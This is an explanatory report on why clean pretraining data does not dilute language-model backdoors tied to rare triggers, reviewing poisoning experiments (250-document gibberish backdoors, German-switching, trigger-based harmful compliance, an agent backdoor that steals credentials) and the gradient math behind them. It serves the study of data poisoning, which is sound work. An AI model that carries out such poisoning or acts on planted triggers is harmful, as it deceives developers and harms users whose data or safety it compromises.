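# Why clean pretraining data does not dilute a backdoor tied to a rare trigger

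## Backdoors, triggers and the two ways of measuring poison

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular string or feature, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means writing or altering documents that end up in the training data so that the model learns something its developers never intended. Almost anyone can supply such documents because large language models learn from public web text, according to *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a notice from the British government's AI Security Institute.

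Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents planted the same backdoor in a small model and in one trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, even though they were a much smaller share of the second model's data. The common explanation is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they never train the model out of the planted behavior. Judging this explanation requires knowing roughly how a model learns from a document and how other documents could interfere with that learning.

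### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare it to a guessing game. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network) to make the token that actually came next more likely in that context. This process repeats token by token, through billions or trillions of tokens.

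The loss measures how bad a model's guess was. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The chapter uses the example phrase "So long and thanks for". Suppose the model has only four words to choose from and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53.

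The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. In the toy example, if training could adjust the four words' scores directly, one step at a learning rate of 1 would raise "all" from 0.44 to about 0.64, while a step at 0.1 would raise it only to 0.46. Tsvetkov (2022) explains in slides for an undergraduate course that too high a rate overshoots and too low a rate takes too long.

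Training does not update the parameters after every token. It handles many sequences together, in a batch, and makes one update from the average loss over all the tokens in it. For a batch of T tokens, with learning rate η and parameters θ, the simplest form of the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/T) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where each g is the gradient from one token. Modern optimizers rescale this step, but the averaging remains.

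Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of "all" lowers the total probability of the other three words. A second document that continues the same phrase with "the" would produce a gradient that pushes "all" back down. Gradients from different documents can oppose each other in this way, most directly when the documents continue the same context differently.

### A backdoor that produces gibberish

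The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the false label. The same idea applies to text. A poisoned document is a training document that someone has written or altered to change what the model learns. Clean data is everything else in the training set, even if some of it is inaccurate or unpleasant.

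The running example here is a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Yiming Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for pretraining, and Souly and colleagues reused it. Each poisoned document contains ordinary text, then the trigger string, then a run of random tokens. The ordinary text trains the model as any other document would. Because the tokens after the trigger are random, the model lowers its loss most by spreading its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. It therefore learns a conditional rule, which is to treat every token as equally likely after the trigger.

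Anthropic, the AI company that ran the 2025 study with the UK institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published samples from a fully trained 13-billion-parameter model. Given the opening of a medical paper, the model continues fluently about drug dosage in patients with organ damage, but when the trigger is added to the end of that opening, it produces fragments of words and symbols from several languages. Gibberish is of limited use to an attacker, but it suits an experiment because researchers can check for it at any point in pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, by contrast, shows up reliably only after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset.

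Researchers usually report how well a backdoor works as an attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the triggered behavior. This suits behaviors that are either present or absent, such as switching from English to German. For gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines perplexity as the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The two measures are on different scales, so gibberish and German-switching results are not directly comparable.

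A working backdoor needs a high success rate, but the behavior must also stay hidden when the trigger is absent. Researchers test this with prompts that contain no trigger and prompts that contain a near-trigger, a string that resembles the trigger. In one of the 2025 study's fine-tuning runs, the backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The model complied on 96% of prompts with the trigger, and behaved normally on all prompts with no trigger and 93% of prompts with a near-trigger.

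NIST's glossary adds that an effective trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common trigger would keep setting off the behavior and make users suspicious. In the explanation examined here, rarity matters because it keeps the trigger out of the clean training data. The two requirements often go together, but a trigger could meet one without the other.

### Counting poison and taking its share

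The amount of poison can be stated as a count or a rate. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents the model trains on, and the poisoning rate is their share of the whole training set, in documents or tokens. Researchers have mostly reported rates (0.1% of the data in the study by Zhang and colleagues), and as recently as 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used the standard description of poisoning a small fraction of the corpus.

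For a single training set, the number of poisoned documents gives their percentage, and vice versa. If the training set grows, the same number becomes a smaller percentage, and training sets grow with models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) concluded from experiments with over 400 language models that, to get the best model from a given computing budget, developers should double the training tokens whenever they double the parameters. This has become a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model trained to that rule Chinchilla-optimal, after the model Hoffmann's team built to test their prediction.

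By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of each model's training data, and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to keep the rate at 0.1%.

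| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Poisoned documents contribute about one token in 29,000 in the smallest corpus and one in 619,000 in the largest. Commercial models train on much more data. Jurafsky and Martin put the training set of Llama 3.1 405B at more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter instead of 20. In that training set, the same 250 documents would make up at most one token in 36 million.

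The rate can also change while the model stays the same size. If developers train the 600-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens instead of 12 billion, the share of the same 250 documents doubles to 0.007%. Experiments can therefore test the effects of count and rate separately without changing the model's size, which might have effects of its own.

The poison count can mean either the number of poisoned documents or the number of times the model encounters one. These are about the same in pretraining, where the model typically meets each document about once, but fine-tuning often passes over the same data several times. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained most of their models for ten passes, so 5,000 poisoned examples meant 50,000 encounters. Counts of poisoned documents in pretraining and fine-tuning are therefore not directly comparable.

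### What "dilution" can mean

If the poisoning rate determined a backdoor's success, adding clean data would weaken the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues say people usually expect clean data to weaken the poison, or at least to leave its effect unchanged. Dilution means that a backdoor gets weaker as clean data is added while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed. The word covers at least three different processes, and a reason to think one of them is absent may not apply to the others.

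Averaging is one way clean data could weaken the poison. Each update is averaged over a batch, so a poisoned document that shares its batch with many clean ones contributes little to the update. Souly and colleagues used an effective batch of 1,024 sequences when they resumed pretraining an existing open model, so a single poisoned sequence in a batch had a weight of 1/1,024. That weight does not depend on the size of the corpus if the batch size stays the same, because a bigger corpus means more batches, and most of the extra ones contain no poison. Averaging would weaken the poison if developers enlarged the batch along with the corpus and kept the learning rate the same. Whether this happens in a real training run depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the optimizer, and hardly at all on what the clean documents contain.

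Whether a clean document trains the model against the planted behavior depends on its content. For example, a text that continues "thanks for" with "the" trains the model against "all". For the gibberish backdoor, the plainest case would be a clean document in which sensible prose follows the trigger string. Learning from that document makes sensible prose more likely after the trigger and gibberish less likely. An update from clean data with this effect is a contrary gradient. If one clean document in a million contained the trigger, the number of such documents would grow in proportion to the corpus, while the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed. If no clean document contains the trigger, clean data supplies no contrary gradients of this kind, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion.

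How strongly clean data opposes the backdoor thus depends on the trigger. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used the first name Michael as the trigger, which an ordinary web corpus would contain many times, nearly always followed by ordinary text. Their poisoned examples were requests from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with an outdated name. The clean examples were the same requests from James or Alice, answered with the current name. Clean examples like these, which share the task and format of the poisoned ones but lack the trigger and the behavior, are called contrastive clean data. They never show the model an ordinary answer to Michael, so it is not obvious in advance whether they weaken the backdoor, leave it unchanged or affect it in some other way.

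A model may learn the backdoor and then forget it, because later updates change parameters that the backdoor relies on. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the corpus, the average gap between them is 48 million tokens for the smallest model in the table and just over a billion for the largest. The largest model therefore trains on about 22 times as much clean text between poisoned documents, which gives it more opportunity to forget. Forgetting does occur in at least some settings. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data alone slowly lowered the success rate of a language-switching backdoor. NIST reports something similar for federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. Most backdoors there fade once the attacker stops taking part regularly.

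The explanation this report examines is mainly about opposition. It holds that clean data produces no gradient against the backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more clean data should do the backdoor no harm. Even if clean data produces no such gradient, the share of poisoned documents could still matter because of averaging and forgetting. Ruling those out takes separate arguments about how training forms its updates and how long a rare association lasts. Together, opposition, averaging and forgetting give decent grounds for expecting the backdoor from a fixed number of poisoned documents to weaken as the corpus grows, so it needs explaining why their number should matter rather than their share.

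## Experiments that separate the number of poisoned documents from their share

Researchers can test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters by keeping the poisoned examples fixed and adding clean ones. In tests on image models in 2021 and on language-model pretraining in 2025, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, once there were enough of them. Later experiments with more complicated behaviors have given less clear results.

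### Captioned images

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP-style models, which learn from images and captions scraped from the web. Training places images and captions in a shared space, moving each image toward its own caption and away from the others. The trained model can label a new image by finding the closest description. The trigger was a small checkered patch in the corner of the image. The poisoned examples paired many kinds of images carrying the patch with captions about one chosen subject, so the model learned to place any image with the patch near those captions.

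Measuring the attack success rate requires training many models, because each model can hold only one backdoor and the results vary a lot between models. For the scaling test, Carlini and Terzis used a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score. They subtracted the average similarity between pairs of ordinary images from the average similarity between pairs of patched images, then divided by the standard deviation among the ordinary pairs. The more similar two images are in the model's representation, the more likely the model is to give them the same label. In one poisoned model, two ordinary images typically had a similarity of 0.1 and two patched images 0.78, a gap of about five standard deviations. Each point in the test came from eight trained models.

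With 300 poisoned examples, the z-score stayed about the same as the training set grew from 50,000 images to 3 million, even though the poison's share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned examples, the attack worked as well as with 300 up to a million images, but dilution weakened it at 2 million and 3 million. Carlini and Terzis inferred that there is a threshold number of poisoned examples above which the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. Their result with 75 examples suggests that this threshold rises with the size of the training set, since 75 were enough for a million images but not for 3 million.

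A rougher comparison in the same study fits neither rule. In an attack with no trigger, which aimed to make the model mislabel one particular image, three poisoned examples among 3 million images succeeded 40% of the time, while fifteen among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Success halved even though the share was the same and the number was five times higher. The two datasets also differed in content, so this is weak evidence that success depends on more than the number of poisoned examples.

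### Pretraining 72 language models

Early work on poisoning the pretraining of language models could not separate the number of poisoned documents from their share. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* measured poison as a share of the training data, using 0.1% for most attacks and as little as 0.001% for the gibberish backdoor. Every model in that study, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share was always the same amount of poison. A share of 0.001% was a million tokens. At the average length of the poisoned documents in the 2025 study, that is about 600 documents, which is close to the numbers that study found.

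Souly and colleagues separated the number of poisoned documents from their share by keeping the number fixed while the clean data grew with the model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions, using three random seeds for each number, which produced 72 models.

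In the test, each model continued the openings of 300 documents that it had not trained on. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was more than 200 for every model size. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

These results rule out the idea that a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data. Since 100 documents were too few for the smallest model, a fixed share would mean that the largest, which trained on about 22 times as much text, needed more than 2,100, but 250 were enough. The required number may not be exactly constant, because the experiment tested no counts between 100 and 250. The results would look the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest 240. "Near-constant" therefore allows the requirement to rise by up to two and a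 half times while the clean data grows 22-fold.

The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly, two models halfway through training had processed the same number of them, though the larger model had processed far more clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the models' ranges of results across random seeds overlapped throughout training. Whatever averaging and forgetting took place did not stop the attack, even when poisoned documents were a billion tokens apart, as they were for the largest model.

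In the comparison across model sizes, larger models also train on more clean data. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide dilution. The runs on half and double the usual data avoid this problem by keeping model size fixed. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20, 40 and 80 billion. The backdoor with 250 documents succeeded in all of these runs. This is the cleanest evidence from full pretraining that extra clean text does not dilute the poison, but it covers only a fourfold range of clean data. The main comparison covers a 22-fold range, but it relies on the assumption that increasing model size does not offset dilution.

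### Switching to German partway through pretraining

Full pretraining runs are costly, so Souly and colleagues ran their wider tests on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints (saved copies) from many stages of training. They tested a backdoor that makes the 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after the trigger.

In one set of runs, the researchers started from the checkpoint halfway through training and continued for 300 steps, with 0.1% to 5% of the sequences poisoned. They plotted the attack's success against the number of poisoned sequences the model had seen so far. The runs fell on nearly the same curve, so a model that had seen a given number of poisoned sequences was about as likely to switch to German whether it had seen a little or a lot of clean text alongside them. Packing many poisoned sequences into one batch raised the number needed,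 but this effect has more to do with the training steps than with the clean data.

These runs mainly show that clean sequences mixed in with the poison do not stop the model from learning the backdoor. This is a narrower claim than the full pretraining runs test. These runs lasted only a few hundred steps, and the researchers measured success while the model was still seeing poison, so it had little time to forget the backdoor.

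Another experiment tested whether clean text that came before the poison makes a backdoor harder to plant. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches and trained each on ten more batches containing only poisoned sequences. They used the same low learning rate for all three, because Pythia's original schedule lowered the rate during training, which would have made the checkpoints hard to compare. Each model switched to German reliably after four poisoned batches, although the last checkpoint had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

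This design removes two of the three ways in which clean data might weaken the poison. The poisoned batches contained no clean sequences, so averaging could not weaken their effect, and the model was tested immediately afterward, which left no time for forgetting. The third possibility is that a long history of clean text makes the behavior harder to learn, and the experiment found no sign of this. However, the experiment does not show how few poisoned sequences are enough, because its four batches held about 4,100 of them, many times more than the 250 documents that worked in full pretraining.

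### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so it allows tests over a wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that refuses harmful requests, to comply when the trigger followed the request. They trained it for one pass on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples along nearly the same curve at every size. They ran each setting five times to estimate the variation between runs.

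Each training set contained poisoned examples (harmful requests with the trigger, answered compliantly), contrastive clean examples (harmful requests without the trigger, answered with a refusal), and harmless instructions. There were always exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, and when the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, all the added data was harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data does not dilute this backdoor, but it does not show what would happen if a developer added 10,000 refusals to 50 poisoned examples.

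The amount of clean data also had little effect on the same attack against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's online service. The attack needed more poisoned examples than it did on Llama, but the researchers could not determine why because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains the model.

A second GPT-3.5 experiment partly fills the gap left by the refusal design. The backdoor made the model answer in German, while the clean data paired questions with English answers. The poisoned examples came from the same pool of questions, with the trigger added and the answer translated, so every clean example contrasted with the poison. The number of clean examples grew from about 1,000 to about 100,000. At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If 50 are enough, their share can fall from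 about 5% to 0.05% with no clear loss of effect. The evidence at the largest size is thin because most settings there had a single run, but in this experiment even closely matched clean data did not dilute the backdoor.

### A formula for the fine-tuning results

Souly and colleagues summarized the Llama runs in a formula. They found it by symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of simple operations for an expression that fits the data. With n as the number of examples in the training set and β as the number of poisoned ones, it reads:

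ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The two 0.86s in the formula have unrelated roles. The first is the maximum success rate, and the second sets how quickly dataset size stops mattering as poisoned examples are added. If E stands for 0.86^β, the success rate is 0.86/n^E. With no poisoned examples, E is 1 and the success rate is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example reduces E by 14%. As E approaches zero, n^E approaches 1 for any dataset size n, so the success rate approaches 0.86.

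Setting the success rate to 50% gives the number of poisoned examples that an attacker would need:

n^E = 0.86 / 0.5 = 1.72

E = ln 1.72 / ln n = 0.542 / ln n

β = ln E / ln 0.86

For a dataset of 1,000 examples, ln n is 6.91, so E is 0.0785 and β is about 16.9. For 100,000 examples, ln n is 11.51, so E is 0.0471 and β is about 20.3. A hundred times more data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about a fifth. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, they would need about 1,690 examples instead of 20.

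The formula also shows where dilution remains. The table gives the success rate it predicts for several numbers of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 17 | 51% | 42% | 35% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

With 50 poisoned examples, dataset size has almost no effect on the backdoor's success. With 10, success falls by nearly two thirds as the dataset grows a hundredfold. Carlini and Terzis found the same pattern with 300 and 75 poisoned images in a different kind of model. Clean data weakens a backdoor that the model has barely learned but has little effect on one it has learned well.

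The formula deserves only limited trust. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike over the range they tested, that adding or removing a few data points can produce a different equation, and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the search is allowed to use. The Llama formula cannot give a success rate above 86%, although one of the study's Llama runs reached 96%. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, they give the formula (2/n)^(0.9^β). It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding the base to 0.9 may account for part of the gap, since small changes in the base change the prediction a lot. The formula for the Pythia experiments does not contain n.

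The fits support the qualitative claim that the required number of poisoned examples rises very slowly with the size of the dataset. Taken literally, the Llama formula implies that increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to a million would raise the required number by only four or five. Nobody has tested that, and the data behind the formula stops at 100,000 examples.

### Where later experiments agree

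Later fine-tuning studies have found the same pattern with other behaviors, although the minimum number of poisoned examples varies widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained models to answer harmful requests containing the trigger with the single word "Sure". Some models then went on to comply with the request, even though the training data contained no harmful answers. The effect took hold at around 50 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000 or 10,000 examples and whether the model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. The study also matched every poisoned example with one refusal, so it has the same limitation as the Llama runs.

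Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) closed that gap for a more complicated behavior in *SilentCall*. They trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands, to add a command that steals the user's credentials whenever the current date fell in a chosen year. The clean examples were the same conversations with an earlier date and without the malicious command, so they were close to ideal contrastive clean data. Over 161 training runs, the researchers separately varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

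No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the training set. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by the poison's share instead, they found no steady trend. Clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often issued the malicious command on ordinary requests as well.

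At one setting near the threshold, four runs in the study that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A few runs near a threshold could therefore easily suggest a false trend with the amount of clean data or hide a real one. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, much less than in the GPT-3.5 experiments.

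### Where the number is not enough

Anthropic limits its claim about 250 documents to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors, and a 2026 experiment suggests the limit is real. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* poisoned the pretraining data of models that later became command-line agents, to make them run an attacker's command. In one set of runs, each model had its own Chinchilla-style corpus: 15 billion tokens for 0.6 billion parameters, 40 billion for 1.7 billion, and 100 billion for 4 billion. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never fired in any of the three finished agents, even though the researchers counted a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command.

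Adding more poisoned documents raised the success rate only erratically. With 2,500 documents, success in the finished agents stayed between 0% and 0.1% for the two smaller models. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, it was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The number of poisoned documents was the same in all three, and their share fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01%, so neither explains this rise and fall. These were single runs, though, and results can vary widely between runs. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times with poison at 0.1%, the final success rate with the same kind of trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

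Two differences make the agent experiment less comparable to the 2025 study than the number 250 suggests. First, its poisoned documents were short, at about 200 tokens each judging by the reported shares, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Using 2,500 documents brought the token count closer, but that also achieved almost nothing. Second, the agent models went through several stages of clean training after pretraining, and the researchers could measure the backdoor properly only after the first of these stages had taught the model the format of a conversation. A result of zero could therefore mean that the model never learned the backdoor, or that it learned it in pretraining and lost it later. The experiment does show that the number of documents needed for gibberish may be far too small for a specific action that must persist through further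 training.

The number of poisoned documents can also mislead because some poisoned examples work better than others. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B with three different backdoors, holding the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which poisoned examples they chose. Most experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, draw their poisoned examples at random, so the thresholds they measure are for a typical set. An attacker who chooses examples carefully may need fewer.

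Some poisoning attacks depend on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned the model Gemma-3 on data meant to make it mention a chosen subject more often. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples did not strengthen the attack while their share stayed at 40%. The finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough therefore does not hold for all data poisoning, and an explanation of that finding has to identify what the gibberish, German and refusal backdoors have in common that this attack lacks.

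## The argument that clean documents give no contrary signal

The gibberish, German and refusal backdoors all depend on a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* whose strength followed the share of poisoned data had no trigger, because it aimed to make the model mention a subject more often in general. The common explanation of the near-constant number starts from this difference. It has four premises:

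1. The trigger does not occur in clean documents.
2. So no clean document penalizes the triggered behavior.
3. So updates from clean documents leave that behavior roughly where it was.
4. Each poisoned document strengthens the behavior by an amount that does not shrink as the corpus grows.

If all four premises hold, the strength of the backdoor depends on how many poisoned documents the model has trained on, not on how much clean text surrounds them. The first three rule out opposition and forgetting, and the fourth rules out averaging.

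A document penalizes a behavior if the behavior would raise the model's loss on that document. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, a model with the gibberish backdoor gives every token the same probability after the trigger, so its loss is ln 200,000, or about 12.2, whatever comes next. On ordinary prose, a model's loss might be about 3 per token. If a clean document had sensible prose after the trigger, the backdoored model's loss there would be about 9 higher per token, and training would push hard against the gibberish. If no such document exists, the model never incurs that extra loss.

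The weakest step in the argument is inferring that clean documents leave the backdoor unchanged because they don't penalize it. Training on a clean document could still weaken the backdoor by accident, because a neural network uses many of the same parameters to process the trigger and everything else.

### Who makes the argument

The argument appeared on 9 October 2025, the day Anthropic announced the study. SoftTalker, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, wrote that the result made sense if the trigger word was very rare, and that the size of the training set would not matter if the word was "only in the documents introduced by the attacker". Another user, FloorEgg, agreed and was surprised that the researchers had not made the point more explicitly.

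A second exchange in the same discussion came closer to the full argument. LudwigNagasena found the result unsurprising, since fine-tuning even the largest models takes only 100 to 200 good examples. gliptic objected that fine-tuning uses only those examples, while the poisoned documents were mixed with much more text. wongarsu answered that none of the other text contained the trigger phrase, so the attacker supplied the only examples of what should follow it. According to frontpage, a site that copies Hacker News discussions, ComplexSystems added that learning the trigger doesn't interfere with anything else the model has to learn.

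In 2026, a reader commenting online on *Phantom Transfer* used the same idea to reconcile two results that seemed to conflict. The reader suggested that clean data would "push back" against a behavior the attacker wants everywhere, so the share of poisoned data would matter, but not against a behavior tied to a rare trigger, so the number of poisoned documents would matter instead.

Souly and colleagues do not make this argument. In their introduction they accept that extra clean data could dilute the poison, and suggest that larger models may make up for this because they learn from fewer examples. In their discussion of related work they add that model size may help the attack if clean data weakens it at least slightly. To explain why poisoned sequences work less well when many share a batch, they propose that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Their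 explanation based on model size differs from the argument in this section on whether there is any dilution to offset. If the argument's four premises are right, there is almost none.

The research paper that comes closest to making this argument is *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026), which compares four kinds of attack. It writes the training objective as the sum of the losses on the clean examples plus the sum of the losses on the poisoned ones. It argues that because the trigger almost never occurs in natural data, the easiest way to reduce the second sum is to learn a shortcut that leads from the trigger to the attacker's response and ignores the rest of the input. This explains why the model learns a precise rule, but not how many examples it needs to learn it. The backdoor experiments all used 400 poisoned and 400 clean examples, so they did not test dilution.

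The argument is easy to accept because it sounds obvious once the result is known. The Hacker News user sfink found the result intuitive but admitted that the opposite might have seemed intuitive too. Working through the mathematics shows which conditions the argument needs.

### Why a larger corpus does not shrink the effect of a poisoned document

Suppose a corpus has N documents, of which k are poisoned. The model trains on each document once, in batches of B, using the plain update described earlier with a learning rate of η. The run therefore has N/B updates.

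The log-odds of a behavior is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. A log-odds of 0 means an even chance, and a log-odds of −7 means about one chance in 1,100. Let z be the log-odds that the model shows the planted behavior when the trigger is present. One update changes z by approximately

Δz ≈ (η/B) · (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_B)

where each a measures how strongly one document's gradient raises z. For a clean document, a is about zero if premise 3 is right. For a poisoned document it is positive. If it has roughly the same value a for every poisoned document, the total change over the whole run is

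total change in z ≈ k · (η/B) · a

The result does not depend on the corpus size N, because a larger corpus only adds more batches. The poisoning rate gives the same result. The average share of poison in a batch is k/N and there are N/B updates, so doubling the corpus halves the share and doubles the number of updates, and their product stays k/B.

The cancellation holds only if the number of updates grows with the corpus. If developers made the corpus ten times larger but kept the number of updates fixed, the model would train on only a tenth of the documents and encounter about a tenth of the poison. If every update averaged over the whole corpus, each poisoned document would have a weight of 1/N, and the poisoned share of the corpus would determine the backdoor's strength unless the number of updates grew with N. If the model makes several passes over the data, the total change is multiplied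 by the number of passes, which is why the number of encounters with poisoned documents matters more in fine-tuning than the number of distinct poisoned documents.

The formula also corrects wongarsu, who took the argument to mean that pretraining should need about as many poisoned examples as fine-tuning. shwaj replied that each example probably has more weight in fine-tuning, and the batch sizes support this. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama in batches of 32 examples and continued Pythia's pretraining in batches of 1,024. At equal learning rates, a poisoned example would have 32 times as much weight in the Llama runs. The argument implies that the required number doesn't change with the amount of clean data within a given training setup, but different setups may need different numbers.

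Souly and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which allows a rough test of the formula. In the GPT-3.5 experiment with German answers, the backdoor passed 80% success with 20 poisoned examples when the learning rate multiplier was 16, and needed 90 when it was 1. Lower learning rates also raised the required number for Llama. The formula correctly predicts that a lower learning rate requires more poisoned examples, but it overestimates the increase. If the total change depended on k times η, reducing the learning rate 16-fold would have raised the requirement from 20 examples to 320.

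The Pythia results fit the formula even less well. When Souly and colleagues poisoned checkpoints using the original learning rates, which were higher earlier in training, the backdoor took roughly the same number of poisoned batches at each checkpoint. The formula assumes small steps and a constant effect per document, and it leaves out how adaptive optimizers rescale each update. Its useful result is that N does not appear, and this does not require the effect to be exactly proportional to the learning rate.

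### An illustration with two parameters

A model with only two parameters makes it possible to follow the argument exactly. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The model predicts whether a document will show the planted behavior, such as a switch from English to German, and its log-odds are

b + w · x

where x is 1 if the document contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The parameter b sets how likely the behavior is in general, and w is the trigger's weight, which sets how much the trigger changes that. Suppose about one clean document in 1,100 switches to German without any trigger. Training on clean text then holds b near −7. At the start, w is 0, so the trigger makes no difference.

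Let y be 1 if the document shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. For this kind of model, known as logistic regression, the gradient of the loss for each parameter is

for b: p − y

for w: (p − y) · x

Every clean document has x = 0, so its gradient for w is exactly zero, whether or not the document switches to German. w therefore keeps the value it got from the poisoned documents, however many clean documents the model trains on.

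A poisoned document has x = 1 and y = 1, so it raises w by (η/B) · (1 − p). Let η/B be 0.1. At the start p is about 0.001, so each poisoned document adds almost exactly 0.1 to w. It also raises b, but the far more numerous clean documents bring b back down. At that pace, 70 exposures would raise the log-odds from −7 to 0, an even chance. But the steps shrink as p grows, to half their original size at even odds, so it takes about 80.

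| Poisoned documents so far | Probability of the behavior when the trigger is present |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 250 | 94% |

These probabilities are the same whether the corpus has a million clean documents or a billion. A backdoor can seem to have a threshold because the probability stays close to zero for the first few dozen poisoned documents and then climbs quickly, even though the log-odds rise steadily from the first one. An attack with 25 documents would look like a complete failure even though it had covered more than a third of the distance to even odds. These figures match the real threshold of between 100 and 250 documents only because of the starting point and step size chosen here, and changing either would move the whole table.

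Makhlouf and colleagues found a similar pattern in how models memorize other rare strings. They prompted seven language models trained on the same public text collection and counted how many real email addresses from the collection appeared in the output. Of the addresses that occurred only once in the training data, 0.2% appeared in at least one run. This rose to only 0.7% for addresses that occurred 6 to 13 times, but to 27% for those that occurred 50 times or more. Repetition seems to have little visible effect at first and a large effect later. Because all the models trained on the same collection, an address that occurred more often also made up a larger share of the data, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the number of occurrences or the share matters.

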